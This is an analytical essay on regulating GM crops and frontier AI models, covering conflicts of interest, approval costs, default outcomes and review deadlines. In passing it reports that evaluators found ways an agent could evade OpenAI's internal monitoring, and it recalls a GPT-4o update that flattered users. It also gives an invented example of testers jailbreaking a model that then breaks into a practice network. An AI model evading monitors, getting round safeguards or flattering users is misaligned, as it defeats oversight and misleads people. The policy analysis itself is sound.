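The highest estimates of industry ties among EFSA's experts come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It reported in 2013 that 59% of the 209 experts on EFSA's panels had direct or indirect ties to companies in the fields EFSA regulates. In 2017 it put the share at 46%. EFSA objected that the group counted ties unrelated to an expert's panel work. The figures are therefore a poor measure of bias, but they show how hard it is to find specialists with no industry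 contact.

EFSA has since tightened its rules, and in 2017 it adopted a two-year waiting period for experts who have worked for industry. Since March 2021, EU law has also required companies to register safety studies when they commission them, so they cannot quietly drop one with an unfavourable result. The law also requires EFSA to publish the studies that support an application, and in serious controversies the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own study.

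These rules do not reach the national officials who vote on GM crops. Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting* (2019), from a party group that opposes the crops, complains that outsiders cannot check the officials' interests because their names are secret. It also argues that companies find it easier to press the Commission when governments deadlock and leave the decision to it. The second argument is less convincing, because the Commission kept Pioneer's maize 1507 waiting for more than 15 years despite EFSA's support and a 2013 court ruling against the delay.

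### Do industry ties change the results?

Several teams have compared the findings of GM studies with the authors' links to companies.

| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Diels and colleagues, 2011 | 94 papers on health and nutrition | Papers with an author employed by industry favoured GM products more often; industry funding alone made no significant difference |
| Klümper and Qaim, 2014 | 147 studies of farm yields, pesticide use and profits | Industry funding made no significant difference |
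| Guillemaud and colleagues, 2016 | 672 papers on how well Bt crops work and how long the effect lasts | Where there was a tie to industry (40% of papers), results that suited the companies were 50% more frequent |

An author's tie to a company seems to matter more than who funded the study, but none of these comparisons can show that the tie changed the result. Companies mostly publish on products that have already passed their own tests, so favourable results would be more common even if every author were honest. Guillemaud and colleagues also suggested that companies choose which questions to study, and that some ties might begin only after a result is known.

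The comparisons also covered only ties to the GM industry. Gilles-Eric Séralini's 2012 study of rats fed GM maize received money from a foundation supported by French supermarket chains, at least one of which advertised GM-free food.

The best check on bias is for someone without a stake to repeat the work. The European Commission funded a two-year rat study that did this and found no harm from the maize. Industry ties therefore don't seem to have led to wrong conclusions about food safety, though they made the findings easier to dismiss. They may have done more damage to research on how long Bt crops will last before pests become resistant, where a favourable result also helps to sell the crop.

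### What approval costs

For *The cost of biosafety regulations* (2005), Pray, Bengali and Ramaswami interviewed companies and public scientists in India about what approval had cost them. Monsanto gave them an itemised list of its approval costs for India's first Bt cotton.

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and office expenses, 1996–2001 | $900,000 | 50% |
| Field trials | $585,000 | 33% |
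| Animal feeding and allergy tests | $235,000 | 13% |
| Studies of pollen, pest resistance and economic effects | $75,000 | 4% |
| Total before approval | $1,795,000 | 100% |

Most of the public argument was about safety tests on animals, but these made up only about an eighth of the total cost. Half went on paying staff for six years, so each year of delay cost about $150,000 even if the company ran no tests. The baseline study of bollworm resistance, which later did the most harm, cost $20,000.

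Pray and colleagues found that delay also mattered more than testing costs for public breeders. The Indian Agricultural Research Institute expected to spend about $54,000 on trials and safety tests for its Bt brinjal and had a grant to cover it. It was ready for trials at ten sites in 2001 but could not expect permission before 2004. The committees also held up its Bt rice for two years. By contrast, a high-protein potato with the full support of the Department of Biotechnology moved through the early stages at almost no cost. A powerful backer in the government could evidently help a public breeder through the approval process.

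Bayer's GM mustard shows how uncertainty can help push a large firm to abandon a crop. Bayer and the companies it had taken over spent $4–5 million on tests in India and abroad. GEAC then asked for further studies that would have cost about $103,000, roughly 2% of what they had already spent. The cost of these studies alone cannot explain why Bayer gave up in 2003. The company cited continuing costs, a possibly small market and doubt about whether India would ever approve the crop.

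Approval costs are higher for companies that sell in many countries, because they need approval wherever the harvest goes. *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford, 2006) gave early estimates, and in 2007 the same researchers put the cost at about $7–15 million for an insect-resistant maize and $6–15 million for a weedkiller-tolerant one. A 2022 industry survey by the consultancy AgBioInvestor gave $43 million, or 37% of the $115 million that companies spent to bring a new trait to market. These figures are hard to compare because estimates depend on the crop, the market and what the researchers count (*A meta-analysis of GM crops regulatory approval costs*, 2023).

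Even at the lower figures, few universities can afford approval in several countries. American public scientists got a virus-resistant papaya approved in the late 1990s, and it saved Hawaii's papaya growers, but few publicly developed GM crops have reached the market since. Approval rules can also protect rival products. A Monsanto official told Pray and colleagues in 2003 that it cost about $200,000 to get a new pesticide approved in India, while the company expected to spend $500,000 on approval for a Bt maize that would replace some pesticide spraying.

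### Royalties and price controls

The first firm to get through an expensive approval process can charge a high price until a competitor is also approved. In India that firm was Monsanto's joint venture with Mahyco, which licensed its Bt gene to other seed companies for a fee on every packet they sold. In 2005 the fee was about Rs 1,250 on a packet that cost farmers Rs 1,600 or more.

Andhra Pradesh took the venture to India's competition authority and in 2006 capped the price of a packet at Rs 750. In December 2015 the central government took over price control nationwide and began to set the fee, allowing Rs 49 a packet in 2016, Rs 20 in 2019 and nothing from 2020. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare (2026) kept the price ceiling at the previous year's level, which was Rs 901 a packet for Bollgard II, Monsanto's second version.

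Farmers gained from cheaper seed. Indian seed companies, which had lobbied for lower fees, also gained because they no longer had to pay Monsanto. Nuziveedu, one of the largest, stopped paying Monsanto the full fee, and the two companies fought over the licence and the patent until they settled in 2021.

In May 2016 the agriculture ministry went further, announcing that the owner of an approved trait would have to license it to any qualified seed company for no more than 10% of the seed's price. The ministry reduced this to a draft within days, but in August Monsanto's side withdrew its application for HTBt cotton and objected to being forced to share its technology. According to BQ Prime's *Despite Knocks And Shocks, Mahyco Reapplies 'In Good Faith'*, Mahyco had cut its Indian research budget by 70% and turned to Africa by 2018, although it later applied again.

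The government had a reasonable case for cutting the fee on Bollgard II, since by 2015 the pink bollworm had become widely resistant to it. Extending the same treatment to products not yet on the market was a mistake. The ministry saved farmers nothing on HTBt seed, which they kept buying illegally.

### Was India's regulator captured?

The Indian government reduced Monsanto and Mahyco's fee to zero and kept their brinjal off the market for nearly 17 years, which it would not have done if the companies had captured it. GEAC did not defer to companies either. It made Mahyco repeat its cotton trials in 2001 and asked Bayer for more studies after Bayer had spent millions.

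But GEAC and the agriculture ministry tended to share the developers' views. In November 2012 the ministry, whose officials had promoted Bt cotton for a decade, told the parliamentary committee that nobody had reported insects resistant to Bt crops in farmers' fields anywhere in the world, although Monsanto had announced in 2010 that pink bollworms in Gujarat were resistant to its first Bt cotton. The pattern continued when the state agricultural research council and a seed industry federation helped to organise the July 2026 meeting that called for faster approvals, and the agriculture ministry issued the statement on its results, as Prokerala reported.

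Opponents succeeded with people who could overrule GEAC, such as ministers, state governments and judges, without ever controlling GEAC itself. Some of those people also had fixed views. Ramesh's decision on brinjal, reproduced in Outlook India's *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal*, lists letters from a former prime minister and from the chairman of the parliamentary agriculture committee, which later investigated GEAC.

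Developers had influence over the scientific review and opponents over the final decision. "Capture" overstates what either side achieved. In most of these cases the influence came from shared training, haste or fear of voters, and there is no proof that anyone bought a decision. Conflict-of-interest rules would have helped with the scientific review but done little about the politics.

### Lobbying by AI companies

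Companies sometimes ask to be regulated. In 1986 Monsanto executives asked the Reagan administration to regulate GM crops, because they thought government oversight would reassure the public. By the early 1990s the company preferred lighter rules and largely got them, according to a New York Times investigation published in 2001. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A regulator should therefore treat a company's support for a rule as a sign of its current interests, which may change.

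AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies on the other side, so it also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

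The AI industry's campaign spending does not seem to have achieved much. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the news outlet Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, though AI was the deciding issue in few races. European GM companies also lost to campaigners despite outspending them. Companies may have more influence over technical details, such as which models a rule covers, because few voters follow them and few officials understand them.

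### Evaluators inside the companies

Scarce expertise is a bigger problem in AI than it was in crops. India had public institutes that bred GM plants, but no public laboratory trains frontier models, so a government that wants experts on them has to hire from the companies or depend on a few non-profit groups. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

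Some of those groups now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the non-profit METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

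This access has already produced criticism that outsiders could not have made. In October METR reported several ways an agent could evade OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring some training runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. Nobody at GEAC saw Mahyco's work that closely. But the companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

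An experiment in Gujarat suggests how much it matters who chooses, pays and checks auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories, which by law had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

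Under the *FRONTIER Act*, AI companies would hire their own verifiers, as factories in Gujarat did under the usual system. Licensing the verifiers, as the bill proposes, should remove the worst ones, but those with licences would still want to please the companies that hire them. Congress could copy the Gujarat experiment by letting the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all the companies.

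### Could a president favour some companies?

A government that can delay a product worth billions can demand something in return for approving it. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this argument in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), a month before the June executive order. Loesel points out that China began in 2022 by requiring companies to register their algorithms. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics. Loesel argues that American reviewers might start by asking about safeguards against cyberattacks, and that a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with its policies.

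Loesel's alternative was voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI unit. Events have weakened that proposal, because OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that summer after a government request, even though a request is among the least coercive things a government can do. The Center for American Progress, on the left, shares the worry and gives the example of a president whose family had invested in a competitor, though nobody has shown that this has happened. Besides court review, it suggests that Congress could give itself the power to reverse a decision to restrict a model.

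India's experience supports the concern about secrecy more than the fear of presidential power itself. Ramesh had clear political interests when he halted Bt brinjal, but he published his reasons and the letters he had received, so critics could identify the weak points within days.

### Would licences protect the leading companies?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues from experience that AI companies would use licences to gain influence over government. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he describes how radio broadcasters gradually persuaded the government to drop the public duties attached to their licences. The licences kept out competitors, and the resulting profits paid for more political influence. Wheeler also recalls shutting down a pirate radio station that ran from a laptop in a Brooklyn attic, and expects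 similar evasion with open AI models. He prefers a new agency that sets standards for everyone. Google, Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument, since they had no common position. Microsoft's president supported licensing, while Meta was giving its models away.

A regulator can approve any number of AI models, but a radio licence has to exclude somebody because two stations cannot share a frequency in the same place. GM crops are closer to AI in this respect, and their record suggests that the main danger to smaller developers is a slow and unpredictable process, more than the price of the tests.

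The usual reply to Wheeler is that a law can exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act's audits, for example, would cover only companies with very large revenues that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If an audit cost such a company $20 million a year, a generous guess, the three-year total would be 0.6% of that $10 billion minimum. Approval takes 37% of the budget of a GM trait. The audits would therefore not drive out a frontier developer, and start-ups would be exempt.

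An exemption based on size gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there or to sell itself to a larger company. Revenue is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do, so a small developer could still release a dangerous model, for example by training it on a stronger model's answers.

Crop regulators have tried exempting products based on their features. Argentina decided in 2015 that many gene-edited plants would not count as GM crops. Agustina Whelan and colleagues reviewed the applications in 2020 and found that small companies and public institutes led the development of the edited products, whereas large multinationals had dominated GM crops. Gene editing is also cheaper, so the lighter rule does not fully explain the difference. An AI regulator could similarly exempt models that tests show to be well short of the frontier in dangerous abilities, whoever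 made them. The exemption would then depend on the quality of the tests and on who carries them out.

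## How should a licensing system decide when evidence or votes are split?

Even good tests by independent evaluators will sometimes leave officials divided, so a licensing system needs a default outcome for when a deadline passes or a vote produces no majority. Suppose a four-member board splits two against two over a new AI model. With the same evidence and the same opinions on the board, the model stays off the market if release requires a majority, but goes on sale if blocking release requires one.

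### Four defaults

| Default | Example | Who must act to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means refusal | India's halt on Bt brinjal | Supporters of the product |
| Silence means approval | The US executive order of June 2026 | The regulator |
| A named official must decide | The European Commission, after national governments reach "no opinion" | The official |
| A temporary licence expires | India's first Bt cotton approval, in 2002 | The company, which must seek renewal |

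Refusal by default protects the public when a regulator is overloaded or the harm would be irreversible. But it encourages officials to do nothing, since few people complain about a product they have never used. Ramesh's condition that studies satisfy "both the public and professionals" made this worse in India, because nobody could tell when supporters had met it.

The United States once approved medicines by default. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA, the medicines regulator, objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She kept returning it as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until European doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. The rule kept thalidomide off the market only because one reviewer was stubborn and had a way to delay the deadline. In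 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

Naming an official gives critics someone to hold responsible, but it does not make the official decide. The Commission delayed a decision on Pioneer's maize for more than 15 years. In the United States, a bipartisan House bill would have the Homeland Security secretary determine when an AI emergency warrants intervention (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*). Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would let the government block models it judges unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, they had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

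A temporary licence forces a decision on a known date, as the expiry of India's first Bt cotton approvals did in 2005.

### The 30-day window and OpenAI's plan

The June order gives the US government up to 30 days for its review, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from a lobbying firm. Accounts differ on whether the draft was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing, while IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes voluntary submission. The two may describe different versions, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would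 have been mandatory.

On the day President Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under this plan, the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not say how much time CAISI should have.

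Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Because running the tests is fairly cheap, Khan expects the main constraint to be hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay far more. The requirement would also be weakest when CAISI had the most work.

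The releases of June 2026 show how easily that could happen. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. If a 30-day review had ended on each date, the reviews would have overlapped by 13 days. An agency with one qualified team would have had only 17 days for the second model, and OpenAI could then have released it with the tests unfinished. A company with something to hide would have a reason to submit its model at a busy time.

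OpenAI's plan puts some pressure on companies to wait. Federal agencies could use only frontier models that had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a company that released a model before evaluation would lose government customers. This would do little to prevent a disaster caused by a model released before it was evaluated. In a later statement, OpenAI called for shared safety bars that determine when development should slow or stop. An evaluator probably could not enforce them without the power to block releases.

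### How much of a product's life does a review use up?

A review takes up a larger share of a product's useful life when that life is short. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June, so a six-month life is not unusually short for a frontier model. The table compares models with GM crops, using the EU's average approval time of 1,763 days between 1996 and 2015. It assumes that a product's useful life starts when it is ready for review and ends on a fixed date, when something better replaces it.

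| Product | Useful life | Review | Share of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 6 months | 30 days | 17% |
| AI model | 6 months | 90 days | 50% |
| AI model | 12 months | 30 days | 8% |
| AI model | 12 months | 90 days | 25% |
| GM crop | 20 years | 1,763 days | 24% |
| GM crop | 10 years | 1,763 days | 48% |

Relative to the product's useful life, a 90-day review delays a six-month model as much as a review of nearly five years delays a crop that farmers grow for a decade. A 30-day review would be only somewhat lighter than what GM developers have faced in Europe.

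The fixed end date suits AI better than crops. Competitors keep working while officials review a model, so a delay permanently shortens the model's useful life. Insects start adapting to a Bt crop only when farmers plant it, so a late approval mostly postpones the crop's useful life rather than shortening it. Even so, at 5% interest, a benefit that arrives 4.8 years late is worth about 21% less.

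The table may also understate the loss for AI, because a model is worth most when it is new. If its value falls steadily to zero over 180 days, the developer loses 31% of the total with a 30-day delay and 75% with a 90-day delay. Customers lose less, because they can keep using the previous model and miss only the improvement.

The real delay can be longer or shorter than the official window. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, points out that the order's 30 days run until the developer gives the model to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. A developer could shorten the delay by submitting an unfinished model while it completed its own tests. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That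 gives officials better evidence about the product people will use, but it lengthens the wait.

### Updates after approval

Developers change a model many times after release. If each monthly update needed a 30-day review, every improvement would reach users a month late and the agency would never stop reviewing. Hayes and colleagues note that a hold would also leave companies exposed to a known security flaw for another month after the developer had fixed it.

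The main proposals require a new review or report only for larger changes. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for re-testing. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would require a developer to publish a new report for a "substantial modification". Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require one when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area or has materially weaker safeguards. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead covers models that "could be modified" to do dangerous tasks well, so officials would have to consider later changes at the first review.

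Ten updates that each improve a model's hacking ability by 10% would make it about 2.6 times as good at hacking, although no single update would cross a 20% threshold. Officials can catch the total increase by comparing each update with the last version they reviewed instead of the version just before it. A threshold based on ability would still miss some harmful changes, probably including the 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered users.

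### What an exit rule needs

A refusal should come with a rule for ending it, starting with the evidence that would change the decision. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency might act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator who had too little time or access. The agency could then block the company's further model releases until the company corrected the violation. A company knows how to complete a missing evaluation, but the list also includes a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Without a measure of "significant", the company could be as stuck as Mahyco was.

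The evidence must also be quick to produce. Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations took more than four years to give their first results, which is longer than any frontier model stays current.

Somebody has to be responsible for the tests and pay for them. Ramesh did not assign anyone to do India's studies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could not make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but it would still choose the auditor. Anthropic suggests pooled industry funding and, in high-stakes cases, assigning evaluators at random, much like a reform that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

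The refusal also needs a review date and a default outcome that applies if officials again fail to agree on that date. The company needs an appeal that is decided while the model is still worth selling. Anthropic's framework includes the option of provisional restrictions that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

### A refused model, step by step

In this invented example, a company submits a closed model for review. Testers use a simple trick to get past its safeguards, and the model breaks into a practice network in 80 of 200 attempts. The best model already on sale succeeds in 20 of 200.

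1. On day 30 the agency refuses a general licence and publishes its reasons, leaving out the details of the trick. It states that the model will pass if it succeeds in no more than 30 of 200 new attempts. Meanwhile, vetted security teams may use the model.
2. The company repairs the safeguards and resubmits the model on day 50. The agency picks an evaluator at random from a licensed list and pays it from a fund to which all large developers contribute.
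3. The evaluator has 14 days to test the model, using tricks the company has not seen.
4. If the model passes, the company gets its licence on day 64 without another vote. If it fails, the company can repair it and try again.
5. If experts dispute whether the test was sound, the head of the agency decides within a week and publishes the reasons.
6. The refusal lapses on day 120 unless the agency renews it using current evidence.
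7. The company can appeal to a court at any point after day 30. The court has two weeks to decide whether the agency followed its own published test, and the refusal stands until then.

The pass mark of 30 is a compromise between rejecting acceptable models and approving more dangerous ones. If the attempts are independent, a model no worse than the one on sale would pass about 99 times in 100, while a model twice as dangerous would pass fewer than five times in 100. Allowing developers to retake the test weakens it, because the more dangerous model would have about a one-in-five chance of passing at least once in five tries. The agency should therefore limit the number of tries or require a larger test each time.

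If the agency compares each new model with the best one on sale, its standard can loosen with every generation. For example, if a new model may succeed in 15% of attempts when the previous best managed 10%, the permitted rate could keep rising by half and reach 76% after five generations. To prevent this, the agency would need to fix the standard in advance and change it only by a public decision.

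Even this quick process would take 36% of a model's six-month life before general release, although security teams could use the model sooner. The company would know from day 30 what it had to do, whereas Mahyco still does not know after almost 17 years.

### Do rivals abroad gain from delay?

The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the executive order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The concern is reasonable because, if the best Chinese open-weight models are about three months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a 90-day review could use up an American model's entire lead on the market.

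A review before release delays sales more than research. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises restrictions just before release because they do not slow development. That is reassuring for a country competing with foreign developers, because the company can keep using the model internally while it trains the next one, and foreign developers cannot train their own models on the model's answers until customers have access.

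The objection is stronger when only one side faces a review. The US framework of August 2026 covers closed models and explicitly avoids restricting open ones after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Chinese developers publish the leading open-weight models, so they avoid a review that their American competitors are asked to undergo. Applying the same tests to every model on the American market would remove that advantage there but would not help American companies in other countries.

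Unpredictable decisions may help rivals more than a fixed delay would. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the June directive ended that access days later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warning that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Foreign customers can plan for a 30-day review, but a sudden withdrawal gives them a reason to choose another supplier.

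The value of a delay also depends on the kind of danger. If a foreign model will soon give attackers the same help, holding back an American one gives defenders a few weeks to repair their systems. If the problem is a fault in one company's safeguards, that company can fix it during the delay whatever its rivals do.

### Do deadlines force approval of what nobody understands?

Deadlines can make officials careless. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff reanalysed the data and disputed the finding. The FDA does not automatically approve a drug when it misses a deadline, so if the finding is right, pressure to meet the deadline was enough to cause mistakes.

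Still, a law can set a deadline without making approval the default. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI cannot finish its review. The extension needs a firm limit, because Europe pauses its deadline whenever the food safety authority asks for more information, and reviews have taken years. It also needs a rule for companies that answer questions slowly, since they would otherwise benefit from letting the deadline pass.

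Extending a review helps only if somebody knows what to test. If nobody does, a longer review will leave the same uncertainty, and an accountable official has to decide openly whether the risk is acceptable. A deadline makes it clear that nobody knows what to test, which an endless review would hide.

### Staged access and limited licences

An unsure regulator can grant a narrower license than the company asked for, limiting a model to a few customers, a few months, or the developer's own computers. US drug law uses different defaults at different stages. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the FDA objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An AI regulator could likewise allow a limited release if it misses its deadline to decide, but require explicit approval for a general release.

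Closed models suit this approach better than crops do. Ramesh rejected a limited release of Bt brinjal because nobody could have kept the crop in the chosen areas. A company that hosts its own model can choose its customers and cut them off, as OpenAI could during GPT-5.6's staged launch.

Limited use also provides more evidence than testers can. If early customers send 10 million requests without a serious incident, the true rate is probably below three in 10 million. At 100 million requests a day, that would still allow up to 30 incidents a day. Early customers are also a poor sample because they tend to be large companies and security teams, while the worst danger comes from attackers, who would not be given early access.

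Choosing those customers also lets officials favour some companies, because early access gives a company a commercial advantage. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Companies could then see why officials had turned them down.

A limited release can also grow until it is no longer limited. While Kelsey was holding up approval of thalidomide, its American distributor gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed research, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. A limited licence for an AI model should therefore cap the number of users or requests and require the company to keep records of both.

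Expiry dates become harder to enforce as customers come to depend on a product. India could have withdrawn Bt cotton fairly easily in the first few seasons, but it could not do so easily now. A licence for an AI model would need to expire within months, before users built their businesses around it.

Staged access is least useful for open-weight models. Once weights leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did, a licence's expiry date has no effect. Because a regulator cannot in practice reverse its approval of open weights, refusal by default is easier to justify for them than for a hosted model.
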